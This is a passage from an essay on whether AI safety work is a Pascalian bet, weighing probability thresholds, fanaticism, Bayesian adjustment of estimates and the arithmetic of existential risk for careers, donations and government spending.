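But state discounting can recommend an option that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse. Kosonen's example has two space programmes that cost the same and might extend humanity's future beyond the billion years it would have on Earth. The possible results depend on which of four events happens:

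| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is better because it does at least as well as programme 2 in every event and better in event B. Suppose, unrealistically, that the threshold is just above 2%, and that someone compares each programme with doing nothing, grouping together events that have the same result. Programme 1 has a 2% chance of lasting 5 billion years and a 3% chance of lasting 2 billion. Programme 2 has a 1% chance of lasting 5 billion years and a 4% chance of lasting 2 billion. They ignore both chances of lasting 5 billion years, so they choose programme 2 for its higher chance of lasting 2 billion. The extra success in event B counts against programme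 1 because it moves that event into a group that is too unlikely to count.

Discounters also have to decide how many acts to consider together. If a career has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and lasts 10,000 working days, the figures are:

| What counts as one choice | Chance of preventing catastrophe | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Lewis (1 in 1 million) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
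|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day's work | 1 in 10 billion | Ignore | Below the safe line | Count |
| One career | 1 in 1 million | Ignore | Count | Count |
| A field of 10,000 careers | 1 in 100 | Count | Count | Count |

Monton and Smith think a person should add up similar choices over a lifetime, which rules out dismissing a career because each day's work has only a tiny chance of mattering. Kosonen uses her example of the asteroid interceptors to argue that people who ignore tiny probabilities should also add up different people's choices. For AI safety, the relevant probability would then be the whole field's chance of preventing a catastrophe. Kosonen thinks ignoring tiny probabilities is implausible without this step.

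Adding up people's choices also has an odd result. Someone with an interceptor should launch it if enough other people have one too, even people far away, but should leave it on the ground if it is the only one in the world.

Small risks can also add up to a harm that nobody counts. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a celebration. Suppose the crowd has 50,000 people and the falling bullet is certain to hit one of them. Each person's risk is 1 in 50,000, which Buffon would ignore, and each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The shot therefore looks better than no shot for each person, although it is certain to injure someone.

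People who discount very small probabilities can even pay for something they already have. Kosonen describes one lottery ticket that wins a modest prize if at least five numbers are right, and a second that wins a great prize only if all seven are. Suppose their chances of winning are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Under Buffon's threshold, the first ticket has some value and the second has none.

Someone who holds the modest ticket learns that they can swap it for the other if they get five numbers right. At that point, the other ticket will have a 1 in 100 chance of winning, so they will want to swap. Today they regard that swap as a mistake, so they will pay a small fee to prevent it, even though they could have kept their ticket for free.

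### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

These problems might only mean that nobody has found the right form of discounting yet. Beckstead and Thomas show that every other theory has unpleasant consequences too.

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This looks like an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², about 99.8%. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999:

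| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems better than stopping, but after an hour of trading the person holds a nearly worthless ticket and dies that night. There are three ways to respond:

- **Accept every trade.** Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. It means giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
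- **Refuse one of the trades.** This is timidity. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- **Deny that the comparisons add up.** Someone could say that every ticket is better than the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

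The argument doesn't assume that we should maximize expected value. Suppose some increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating this trade enough times leads from a sure thing to a gamble with any probability above zero, however small. If transitivity also holds, the last gamble must be better than the original sure thing.

Someone who uses a threshold is timid. With Buffon's threshold, they accept 9,205 trades and refuse the 9,206th, because it would take the probability below 1 in 10,000. With a threshold of one in a million, they refuse the 13,809th trade, and with Monton's, the 35,215th. By then they have already exchanged a guaranteed year for a ticket that will almost certainly fail, so a low threshold still allows most of the recklessness they wanted to avoid.

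*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that people who ignore very small probabilities could start their reply by treating each slight fall in probability as negligible. But fifty thousand such falls add up to almost the whole probability, so these people still have to refuse a trade somewhere or give up transitivity.

Timidity has further drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 10% chance of running and saves 1,000 people if it does. An improved machine saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 when it malfunctions. Each version seems clearly better than the last. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody when it malfunctions. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person who thinks no number of extra lives can make up for that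 fall must reject one of the improvements.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel refuses to choose among the three responses. His *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable attitude to the devil's offer of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it is less help to someone choosing a career, who needs to know how large the stakes must be before decision theory stops working.

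### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Most philosophers treat fanaticism as a sign that something has gone wrong, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. The strongest support for rejecting it comes from intuition, and people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If so many people wrongly treat 1% as zero, their feeling that one in a billion doesn't matter is weak evidence against fanaticism.

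Wilkinson then offers a dilemma, one side of which is to avoid fanaticism by letting the judgement of a gamble change with its scale. Someone who does this might prefer a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one person for certain, but reverse their preference when a billion times as many lives are at stake. This would make sense for money, but Wilkinson thinks it makes no sense for lives, because each life is worth the same however many are saved.

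The alternative is to give enormous importance to tiny differences in probability. Someone who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 prefers a 1 in 9,999 chance of saving one person to a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving every person who will ever live. Few people could estimate a real probability precisely enough to know whether it was above or below the threshold.

His final argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. This principle is hard to deny, and many people who reject expected value accept it. Wilkinson shows that uncertainty about things outside anyone's control can make a long shot the better option under this principle.

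Suppose someone would choose a sure good over a long shot, whatever they knew about the past. Now suppose they are uncertain enough about how much good and bad there was in ancient Egypt. When they add that unknown amount to both options, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure good to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. They must now take the long shot, although neither option changes anything about Egypt.

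They could also spend years studying the ancient Indus Valley until they knew exactly how much value it contained. They know in advance that they would refuse the long shot whatever they found. But if they choose before doing the research, they have to take it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument works only for certain kinds of uncertainty, such as a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve. The curve's width must be at least the sure good divided by the probability of the long shot. Comparing one certain life with a one in a million chance therefore requires a width of at least a million lives. A chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰ requires a width of at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives, which is much harder to defend.

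Wilkinson concedes that people may know enough about Egypt to rule out such wide uncertainty. But he cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to favour many long shots with a probability of at least one in a billion. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject expected value often have to accept a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough benefit.

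### Judging a probability by its support

Under another approach, small probabilities still count, but how much they count depends on the evidence for them. Holden Karnofsky proposed a version of this in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* as a solution to Pascal's mugging. He argued that before looking at an estimate of a project's value, a donor should have a rough idea of how much good similar projects usually do. The donor should then adjust this towards the estimate, but only a little if the estimate is unreliable.

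If both the starting beliefs and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, the calculation is:

**adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)**

Here m is the average result the donor expected, s is the standard deviation around that average, x is the new estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose a donor expects charities to save 2 lives per $10,000, with a standard deviation of 1. A new charity appears to save 20. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the adjusted estimate is:

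(2 ÷ 1 + 20 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 9) = 3.8 lives

If careful trials had reduced the error to 0.5, the result would be 16.4 lives. If the estimate were a rough guess with an error of 10, the result would be 2.2 lives, hardly more than the donor first expected.

Under the same formula, a larger promise can give Pascal less reason to pay the mugger. Suppose his prior has a mean of 0 happy days and a standard deviation of 1, and he thinks the error in any promise is as large as the promise itself. A promise of 10 happy days is then worth about 0.1 of a day, and a promise of 1,000 is worth only 0.001.

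This result depends heavily on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Yudkowsky's original puzzle started from Solomonoff induction, under which vast payoffs are much less improbable, so the adjustment may not stop the mugger. The size of the adjustment also depends on whether a donor compares AI safety with, for example, bednets or earlier efforts to prevent nuclear war.

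In a follow-up, GiveWell recommended checking whether a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness meets a minimum standard, then focusing more on the strength of the evidence than on the size of the estimate. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and gives less weight to an estimate that rests on shaky reasoning, even if it has already been adjusted. Lewis's approach counts such doubts only once, in the probability.

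The optimizer's curse is another reason to distrust impressive estimates. When people choose the option that looks best, they tend to choose one whose value they have overestimated. Suppose ten projects would each save 100 lives, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 177. If the standard deviation is only 5, it will be about 108. So in a mix of solid and speculative projects that are equally good, the one with the highest estimate will usually be speculative.

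Coverage Critic (2019) argues that this also affects donors who never write down a formula, because they compare uncertain options and pick the one that seems best. Both Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, recommended Bayesian adjustment as the remedy. Ozy Brennan says in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, always choosing non-speculative projects does more good than sometimes choosing speculative ones, no matter how impressive the speculative ones look.

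In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Richard Chappell proposes that a small probability isn't Pascalian if it is either "not ridiculously tiny" or robustly grounded in evidence. He supports the second condition by imagining larger and larger elections. Population size cancels out of the expected benefit of a vote, so if voting is worthwhile in a country of a million people, it should also be worthwhile in one of a trillion.

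The voting example is convincing because people understand how votes decide elections. They have no comparable model of how one person's career could prevent an AI catastrophe. But under Chappell's first condition, a 10% estimate isn't Pascalian even if it is poorly supported. It may be wrong, and people can argue about it like any other estimate.

Another commenter described how a poorly supported estimate can keep shrinking during an argument. Someone claims there is a 1% chance of a disaster. A critic spends a minute on an objection that lowers the estimate to 0.1%, then another minute on one that lowers it to 0.01%, and has five more objections of similar quality but no time to give them. The first person replies that the stakes are so large that even 0.01% is enough. But if each remaining objection would also cut the estimate tenfold, the five together would lower it to one in a billion,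 and the listener should take that into account now.

### Whether the argument also supports the opposite act

The reversal test dismisses any argument that supports the opposite act equally well, no matter how likely the disaster is. In an example from the commenter who proposed the test, a woman called Cassie has made 100 specific and varied predictions, all correct. She now predicts that her country will probably explode. Everyone can save it by stamping the same foot at the same moment, but nobody knows which foot, and the wrong one may destroy the country immediately.

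A politician starts a campaign for stamping the left foot. Doom is likely and Cassie's record is excellent, but the campaign is as likely to destroy the country as to save it, so it fails the test. Asking Cassie about the right foot would pass the test, because finding out more doesn't carry the same danger.

The test works well when the reasons on each side are equal, but that is difficult to establish when the stakes are enormous. An unseen rival might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet, but only the mugger has promised him anything. If that promise makes paying even slightly more likely to bring the reward, a large enough reward turns the slight difference in probability into a large difference in expected value. The test therefore can't replace a threshold or a sceptical adjustment in the original mugging.

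It is more useful for AI safety, where the main doubt is often whether a project helps or harms. A researcher can ask what evidence suggests that a project will lower the risk, and whether there is equally good evidence that it will raise the risk.

### The rules applied to three probabilities

A rule that ignores tiny chances can be applied to a baseline risk of 1/10 or 1/100, or to one career's one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. The table assumes that the career makes things better on balance, except in the last row.

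| Rule | Baseline of 1/10 | Baseline of 1/100 | Career with a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, or fanaticism | Counts | Counts | Counts in proportion |
| Tail discounting at 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts, because the catastrophe itself is above the threshold |
| State discounting at 1 in 10,000, one career at a time | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| The same, for a field of 10,000 careers | Counts | Counts | Counts as part of a 1 in 100 chance |
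| State discounting at 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Karnofsky's adjustment | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks, probably by more |
| Chappell's criterion | Not Pascalian | Not Pascalian | Not Pascalian, but only just |
| Reversal test | No verdict | No verdict | Depends on whether the work is more likely to help than to harm |

The table has no row for Smith's view because it allows people to ignore small chances but doesn't require them to, and he sets no single threshold. The reversal test doesn't apply to the baselines because it applies to acts, and a baseline risk isn't an act. Chappell accepts that a probability of one in a million is large enough not to be Pascalian. A career with a lower chance of success would need strong evidence for that chance to avoid being Pascalian, and the evidence is poor.

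The effect of Karnofsky's adjustment depends on the starting point. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance that a new technology causes an existential catastrophe, and a 1 in 10 billion chance that any one career prevents one. If the sceptic trusts the new estimates as much as the starting points and averages each pair on a logarithmic scale, the baseline of 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 1,000, and the baseline of 1 in 100 becomes about 1 in 3,200. The chance that a career prevents a catastrophe becomes 1 in 100 million.

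Those figures are medians, and expected value depends on averages, which are higher. If the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the average is about 14 times the median, which gives the career roughly a 1 in 7 million chance. This is a smaller probability to multiply by the stakes, but Karnofsky's formula doesn't reduce it to zero.

To dismiss the career only because the probability is small, a critic therefore has to use a threshold above one in a million, apply it to the chance of making a difference, and consider each career separately. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, warns that it is hard to find a rule that undermines such long-term projects without also undermining seatbelts, voting or safer nuclear reactors. Adding up each person's choices over a lifetime would put wearing a seatbelt above the threshold, but not most people's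 voting.

Whether the career passes also depends on the estimate used. If the next person to join the field has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, the career no longer meets Lewis's one in a million standard by itself, though that chance is still 200 million times Monton's threshold.

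## Whether the case needs an astronomically large future

A one in a million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself make a career in AI safety a Pascalian bet, because the size of the stakes also matters. If the lives of people alive today are enough to justify the career, the case for it doesn't depend on guesses about the distant future. The charge that it is a Pascalian bet is much harder to answer if only trillions of future lives could justify it.

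### Bostrom's arithmetic

The 10⁵² future people that Dylan Matthews heard about in 2015 come from Nick Bostrom, who used the figure in a 2013 paper. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, started with a more modest one. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth:

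10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

The figure of 10⁵² assumes that future civilisations spread through space and run minds on computers. Bostrom gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and considered a reduction in risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He wrote that even this would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give far more:

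10⁻² × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

He added that one might therefore argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

The minute numbers in Bostrom's examples are reductions in risk, and he chose them to show how little the work would have to achieve. He didn't think the risk itself was minute. The same paper describes 10–20% as a fairly typical estimate of total existential risk this century among people who had studied it, though he warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

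They still drew the charge because the argument works equally well for almost any reduction in risk. Someone who accepts it has little reason to find out whether a project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ or by 10⁻²⁰, since the project beats saving a billion lives in either case if the future is large enough. Pascal was in the same position once he agreed to multiply the probability by the payoff. Balfour makes the resemblance explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a mugger uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential to exploit a descendant of Pascal.

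### Counting only people alive now

About eight billion people are alive today. If a catastrophe would kill all of them, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

For comparison, Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, takes from GiveWell a cost of about $3,000 to save a life with vitamin A supplements. Someone who gave $10,000 a year to such a programme for 40 years would save about 133 people. The table compares this with a career in AI safety:

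| Career's chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved, among people alive now | Compared with the donor's 133 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 60 times as many |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 6 times as many |
| 1 in 60 million | 133 | The same |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | About 170 times fewer |

The case is strong at 1 in 1 million and still good at 1 in 10 million. It stops being better than the donations at about 1 in 60 million, and at 1 in 10 billion it is far worse than them.

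These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of AI safety work. A takeover might not kill everyone, and if it killed half of the people now alive, as Ryan Greenblatt expects, each figure for lives saved would halve. Many of today's adults would die of something else before a catastrophe in 2080. On the other hand, the table leaves out the value of preventing the survivors from permanently losing control of their future, and of saving the lives of children born next year.

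Donors can make the same comparison. At $3,000 per life, $1 million spent on vitamins saves about 333 people. Petra Kosonen's cautious assumptions, which include a 0.1% baseline risk, imply that $1 million spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, which equals 80 present lives saved in expectation. With a 10% baseline risk, the chance rises to 1 in a million and the expected number of lives saved to 8,000. A donor who cares only about people alive now should therefore choose vitamins if the baseline risk is 0.1% and AI safety if it is 10%.

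Counting only present lives also protects the argument from Pascal's mugger, who can always promise more happy days but can't increase the number of people now alive. An action with less than a 1 in 8 billion chance of preventing extinction is worth less than saving one person for certain. If a $1,000 donation cuts the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, that probability is too small to justify the donation, and the money should go elsewhere.

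### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument about public spending, using the methods that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

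They propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is:

1. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of them. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
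2. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if we give no weight to future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the benefits to over five times the cost. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

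The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. To break even for Americans now alive, the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points, or about 4% of the ten-year risk they assume. If that risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove about 40% of it, which is much harder to believe.

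Most of the money would also go toward dangers other than AI. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for protection against pandemics. Their result supports preventing catastrophes in general, and supports AI safety only to the extent that its $10 billion contributes to the overall reduction in risk.

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

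Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could eliminate. Spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. With no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. When he tried 10 million combinations of less certain inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them.

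Nobody has measured how well such spending would work, and the result is very sensitive to the baseline risk. If Jones assumes a ten-year risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend falls to zero. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is only about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Someone who accepts that figure and Jones's other assumptions would spend nothing, at least if they give no weight to future generations.

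Shulman and Thornley have another reason to leave out the distant future. They think the argument from astronomical stakes "overshoots", because it also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley believe a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

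### What present people stand to gain from AI

Counting only people alive now gives much clearer support to safety research than to a long pause in AI development. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with the 40 years an average person now has left. Launching it at once would increase life expectancy if:

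(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the risk can fall while people wait, and the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

If superintelligence could have prevented every death in a given year, delaying it by that year would mean about 62 million more deaths. To save as many people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. Safety work that causes no delay avoids those deaths, and it is worth even more on Bostrom's assumptions, because each person it saves may live for centuries. But those centuries are speculative, and someone who needs them to justify the work is closer to arguing from enormous stakes.

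### How a high risk makes a vast future less likely

One commenter on Ozy Brennan's essay took the tiny probability to be the chance that septillions of people will live in the future. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction soon makes that chance smaller. If so, quoting a high p(doom) would strengthen the objection.

The chance of a vast future depends on how long the danger lasts. A 10% risk that occurs only once lowers that chance by just a tenth. If humanity faces a 10% risk every century, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Its chance of surviving for a million years is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸.

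The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, turned this into a general argument. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts a high risk for the sake of argument and extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The probability of extinction in each century is r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

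v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

With a 10% risk, the future is worth nine centuries like this one. With a 1% risk, it is worth 99.

Now suppose that some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The benefit is:

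(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = fv

The risk cancels out. A higher r means that the work prevents extinction more often, but also that humanity can expect a shorter future when it does. The table gives some examples:

| | r = 10% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 9v | 99v |
| Cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Cutting it by one percentage point | 0.1v | v |
| Cutting it by one in a million | 0.00001v | 0.0001v |

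The bottom two rows are worse for pessimists, because the same absolute reduction in risk is worth only a tenth as much when the risk is 10% as when it is 1%. At the higher risk, the people it saves will probably die out sooner.

Safety work still has value under this model. If ten billion people live in each century, reducing a 10% risk by one chance in a million is worth 100,000 lives. Counting only people alive now gives 8,000 lives, while Bostrom's smaller estimate of the future population gives ten billion. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and on these assumptions the claim is false.

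Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. Thorstad considers a future in which value grows with the square of time, so the hundredth century is 10,000 times as valuable as the first. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth less than five centuries like ours. Without growth, and at the same risk, cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century.

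### A dangerous period followed by lasting safety

The stakes become astronomical again if the danger is temporary. Many people who think the risk is high believe humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it has powerful technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect about 10,000 more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, is worth 100v, a thousand times as much as in the constant-risk model. If this century's risk were 1%, cutting it by a tenth would be worth only 10v, so the same proportional cut is once again worth more when the risk is high.

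Both the length of the dangerous period and the level of risk afterwards matter a great deal. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3v |

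Even the largest result is far below Bostrom's numbers. Humanity could expect another billion years only if the later risk fell to about one in ten million per century.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and later technology will probably be more powerful. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting such a large fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend enough on safety to drive the risk down, but the model assumes that consumption causes the danger, while pessimists mostly blame technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

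Thorstad sets aside the most relevant possibility, that AI itself ends the dangerous period. Bostrom suggests that a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and defend against new bioweapons. If so, solving the alignment problem might also remove much of the later risk. But the case for AI safety would then also assume that the AI remains aligned, that somebody uses it to reduce other dangers, and that the arrangement lasts far longer than any human institution has.

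*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that sceptics have to be too confident that humanity won't have a lasting, safe future. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Someone who gives a lasting, safe future a 1% chance isn't relying on a minute probability at that step. Yet 1% of ten million centuries is still 100,000 centuries, enough to make the expected value astronomical again.

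This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that the risk will stay constant. But the 1% is as much a personal judgement as any p(doom), with even less evidence for it. It also has to be multiplied by the chance that one actor makes a difference.

### When the value of the future rests on minuscule probabilities

Tarsney compared spending $1 million on global health with spending it on reducing existential risk, using inputs unfavourable to the second option. He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, its chance of surviving that period would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars would buy about two trillionths of that work, so it would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Counting only people alive now, the expected benefit would be less than a thousandth of a life saved.

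The benefit after those thousand years depends on how long it lasts. A later catastrophe could wipe out the people whom the money saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place anyway. Tarsney calculated how rare such events must be for the money to do more good than the health programme:

- If humanity spreads through space, there must be fewer than about 1.35 per 10,000 years.
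- If it stays on Earth, there must be fewer than about 1.2 per 100 million years.

A constant 10% risk of extinction per century is too high in both cases. A risk of 1% per century is just low enough if humanity settles space, but about 8,000 times too high if it doesn't. The risk can be higher under more favorable assumptions. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth becomes 100 times as valuable as now, the work does more good even with an event about every 170 years.

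The result changes when Tarsney allows for uncertainty. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that these events happen at most once in a million years. With his other inputs unchanged, reducing existential risk then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programme. But nearly all of that expected value comes from the case in which humanity settles space, the future is very stable, and this donation makes the difference. The chance of all three is about 2 in 10²⁰, below even Bradley Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion.

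Someone more optimistic doesn't need to rely on such small probabilities. Tarsney thinks the probability could be one in 100 million or higher if $1 million has a one in ten million chance of making the difference and a vast and stable future is more likely than not. He concludes that the case for putting the far future first relies either on plausible but uncertain claims about the world or on a willingness to maximize expected value even when doing so is fanatical.

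### Which versions of the case are Pascalian

The table applies these results to AI safety. For the vast future, it uses the 1% chance from the reply to Thorstad:

| Version of the case | Probability it relies on | Is it Pascalian? |
|---|---|---|
| A government programme, for people alive now | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| A career, for people alive now | 1 in 1 million | Only if one in a million is too small to count |
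| A small donation, for people alive now | 1 in 10 billion | No, but other charities do more good |
| A career, for a vast future | 1 in 100 million | Arguably |
| A small donation, for a vast future | 1 in 1 trillion | Yes |
| Any reduction in risk, however small, for 10⁵² lives | No lower limit | Yes |

Someone who would choose a career in AI safety just to protect people alive now isn't making a Pascalian bet if they also care about the distant future, because they would make the same choice without that concern. The charge of making such a bet applies to people whose chance of success is too low for present lives to justify the work, but who do it anyway because the future might be enormous.

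Who is in that position depends partly on the baseline risk. If the field removes a tenth of the risk and 10,000 careers share the credit, each career saves an expected 8,000 people alive today at a baseline of 10%, and 800 at 1%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, each saves about 300, still more than the donor's 133. At Thorstad's one in five million, each saves less than a fiftieth of a life, and only a vast future could make the career worthwhile. A high p(doom) can therefore help answer the charge, but only if the work reduces the risk enough to be justified by the lives of people already here.
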